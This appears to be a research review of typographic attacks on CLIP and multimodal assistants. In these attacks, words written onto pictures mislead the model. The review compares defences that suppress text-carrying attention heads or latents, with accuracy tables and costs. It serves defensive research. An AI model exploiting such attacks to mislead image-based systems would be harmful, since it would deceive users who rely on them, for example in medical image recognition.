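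A written word affects CLIP's answer only if information about it reaches the CLS token, which happens through attention. Each attention layer has several parallel heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens it takes information from. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tracked this transfer by training linear classifiers on the CLS token of attacked pictures. Classifiers for the object improved gradually from layer to layer, while those for the added word did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply and were more than 99% accurate at the last layer of every model.

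To find the heads responsible, the researchers added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. If $A_{h,t}$ is the attention that the CLS token pays to patch $t$ in head $h$, the head's score on one picture is

$$T_h = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}} ,$$

the share of its attention to patches that falls on the writing. They took the heads in order of their total scores and set each head's contribution to the CLS token to zero. They kept the change if it raised accuracy on attacked pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by 1 point.

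The resulting sets were small, ranging from 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of five OpenCLIP encoders to 29 of 288 in the second smallest. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on attacked ImageNet pictures and by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100. Accuracy on ordinary pictures from the same 100 ImageNet classes changed by less than 0.7 points, although one encoder lost 1.7 points on a dataset of aircraft. The search took about an hour on one processor for the smallest encoder, compared with four hours for training Defense-Prefix, but for the second smallest it was no faster than that training.

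Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, running a standard text detector on each picture and blurring any text it found. On attacked ImageNet pictures, this beat Dyslexify for all five encoders, by 2 to 11 points, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. It needs an extra detection step for every picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the encoder once. The added words in this test were cleanly printed, which probably made them easy to detect. Still, someone who only wants a robust classifier has little reason to look inside CLIP. The work on heads and latents is mainly useful for understanding how CLIP handles writing.

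### A dictionary for each head

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used sparse dictionaries to choose the attention heads. Their model encodes each head's output separately, so every latent belongs to one head. A joint decoder predicts what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream. They trained these dictionaries on unlabelled ImageNet images for the last fifth of the layers in each of five OpenCLIP encoders.

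They tried two ways of identifying heads that carry information about written words. One uses Clarity, the average similarity between the images that activate a latent. Images that have only writing in common look very different from one another, so heads whose latents have unusually low Clarity are candidates. The other adds words to images and measures how much of each latent's activation comes from the patches with the words. In the selected heads, they made the CLS token attend only to itself, so that it received nothing from the patches.

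The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five encoders. In the last row, a selected head is blocked only on pictures where its output is unusually large.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by Clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
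| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Clarity, blocked only when active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The numbers in the Dyslexify row come from Liu and colleagues' own run of the method. The results Hufe and colleagues published for it average 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three attack sets, so the new method has a clear lead only on Disentangling.

The small loss on ordinary pictures is also an average. The version of Clarity that needs no labels lost 3.3 points on the largest encoder. Blocking heads only when they are active reduced this loss to 0.4 points, but the researchers chose the threshold for that using attacked pictures with known labels.

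Liu and colleagues included a random control, which the work on latents lacks. For each encoder, they blocked 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the set chosen with Clarity. On attacked pictures, the average effect of the random sets ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, compared with gains of 13 to 23 for the Clarity sets. The choice of heads therefore matters, although for the largest encoder the best random set came within 0.2 points of the Clarity set.

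The dictionary matters less. The researchers measured how well each method's ranking of heads agreed with the benefit of blocking each head alone. In ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.71 for Clarity, 0.57 for text attribution and 0.65 for a version of text attribution without a dictionary. In ViT-H/14, the figures were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40. Only Clarity needs a dictionary, and its advantage is that nobody has to add words to any picture. Clarity works better when each head has its own encoder. With an ordinary dictionary of the same size, its correlation fell to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

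### Do reading and seeing use separate latents?

Blocking a few heads or deleting 1% of latents restores much of CLIP's accuracy on attacked pictures and lowers it only slightly on ordinary ones. CLIP must therefore carry much of the information about written words separately from information about objects. The evidence is stronger for heads than for latents, because the work on heads covers five encoders and includes random controls.

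The selected heads seem to respond to the visual form of writing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text-attribution ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even the ranking from a blank border predicted the benefit of blocking about as well, so some of these heads may respond to both text and the edges of a picture.

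Individual latents inside the heads are more specific than the heads themselves. In a test with 100 different added words, 69% of the text-responsive latents in the last layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of the ten pictures that activated them most strongly. A head can therefore carry all kinds of writing while its latents distinguish particular words. That would explain why blocking heads is effective, since it stops all words at once, including those whose latents would not stand out in an average over many words.

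Some latents could still respond to both a thing and its written name. Goh and colleagues found many neurons that do, along with purely typographic ones, such as a detector for "-ing". They also found neurons that combine concepts with similar spellings, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which suggests that spelling can influence how CLIP groups meanings. But they studied neurons in an older type of encoder, and a dictionary might split a neuron that responds to both object and word into a separate latent for each.

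Nobody has counted how many latents are mixed in this way. Joseph and colleagues' method cannot identify them, because it compares pictures with and without added words but does not test whether a selected latent also responds to the object that the word names. A direct test would measure each latent's activation on four kinds of picture: a dog, the word "dog" on an unrelated background, scrambled letters on the same background, and a dog labelled "cat". A mixed latent would respond to the first two but not the third. The fourth would show whether the wrong word weakens the latent's response to the dog. Deleting only the mixed latents would show how much of CLIP's vulnerability depends on them and how much recognition of real dogs suffers.

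### What suppressing words costs

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of the damage Dyslexify does, because few ImageNet classes depend on reading. Hufe and colleagues tested reading directly by having CLIP choose the word shown in a picture from a short list. With Dyslexify, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest encoder and from 63.5% to 51.3% in ViT-H/14. Across all five encoders and both list lengths, the losses ranged from about 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the modified encoders only where misleading text is a greater risk than the loss of reading, as in their test on photographs of skin lesions. In that test, added words lowered melanoma recognition accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

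ViT-H/14 still picked the right word about half the time, so heads other than these must also carry enough information to tell many words apart. Joseph and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not measure how their methods affect a model's ability to read words.

### Assistants that have to read

An assistant such as LLaVA needs to be able to read, because people ask it about signs, labels and documents. The defences for CLIP are also less suited to it. In CLIP, a written word affects the answer only after attention carries its information to the CLS token, so blocking that transfer is enough to stop the attack. LLaVA's language model receives the image tokens directly, including those that cover the writing. Hufe and colleagues note that their method leaves these tokens unchanged, so the written word can still reach the language model.

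Liu and colleagues adapted their method to assistants by setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token in the image encoder. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about attacked pictures at three levels of difficulty. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% of the questions correctly without an attack and 49.9% with an attack at the easiest level. Suppressing the heads raised accuracy at that level to 52.3%. In a separate run, suppressing random heads from the same layers gave almost the same gain, and the selected heads did clearly better only on the hardest questions. Qwen3-VL 8B improved by about 2 points at every level, and InternVL3.5 8B did not change. These gains are much smaller than the damage from the attack and the gains in CLIP.

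Better suppression in the image encoder would not solve the problem, because in LLaVA only the language model receives the question. If a photograph shows an apple labelled "iPod", the correct answer is "apple" when the user asks what the object is and "iPod" when the user asks what the label says. Blocking heads only when they are active does not help, since they would be just as active in both cases. It would be useful to ask both questions about the same pictures and look for latents in the language model that reduce the written word's influence on the first answer without harming the second.
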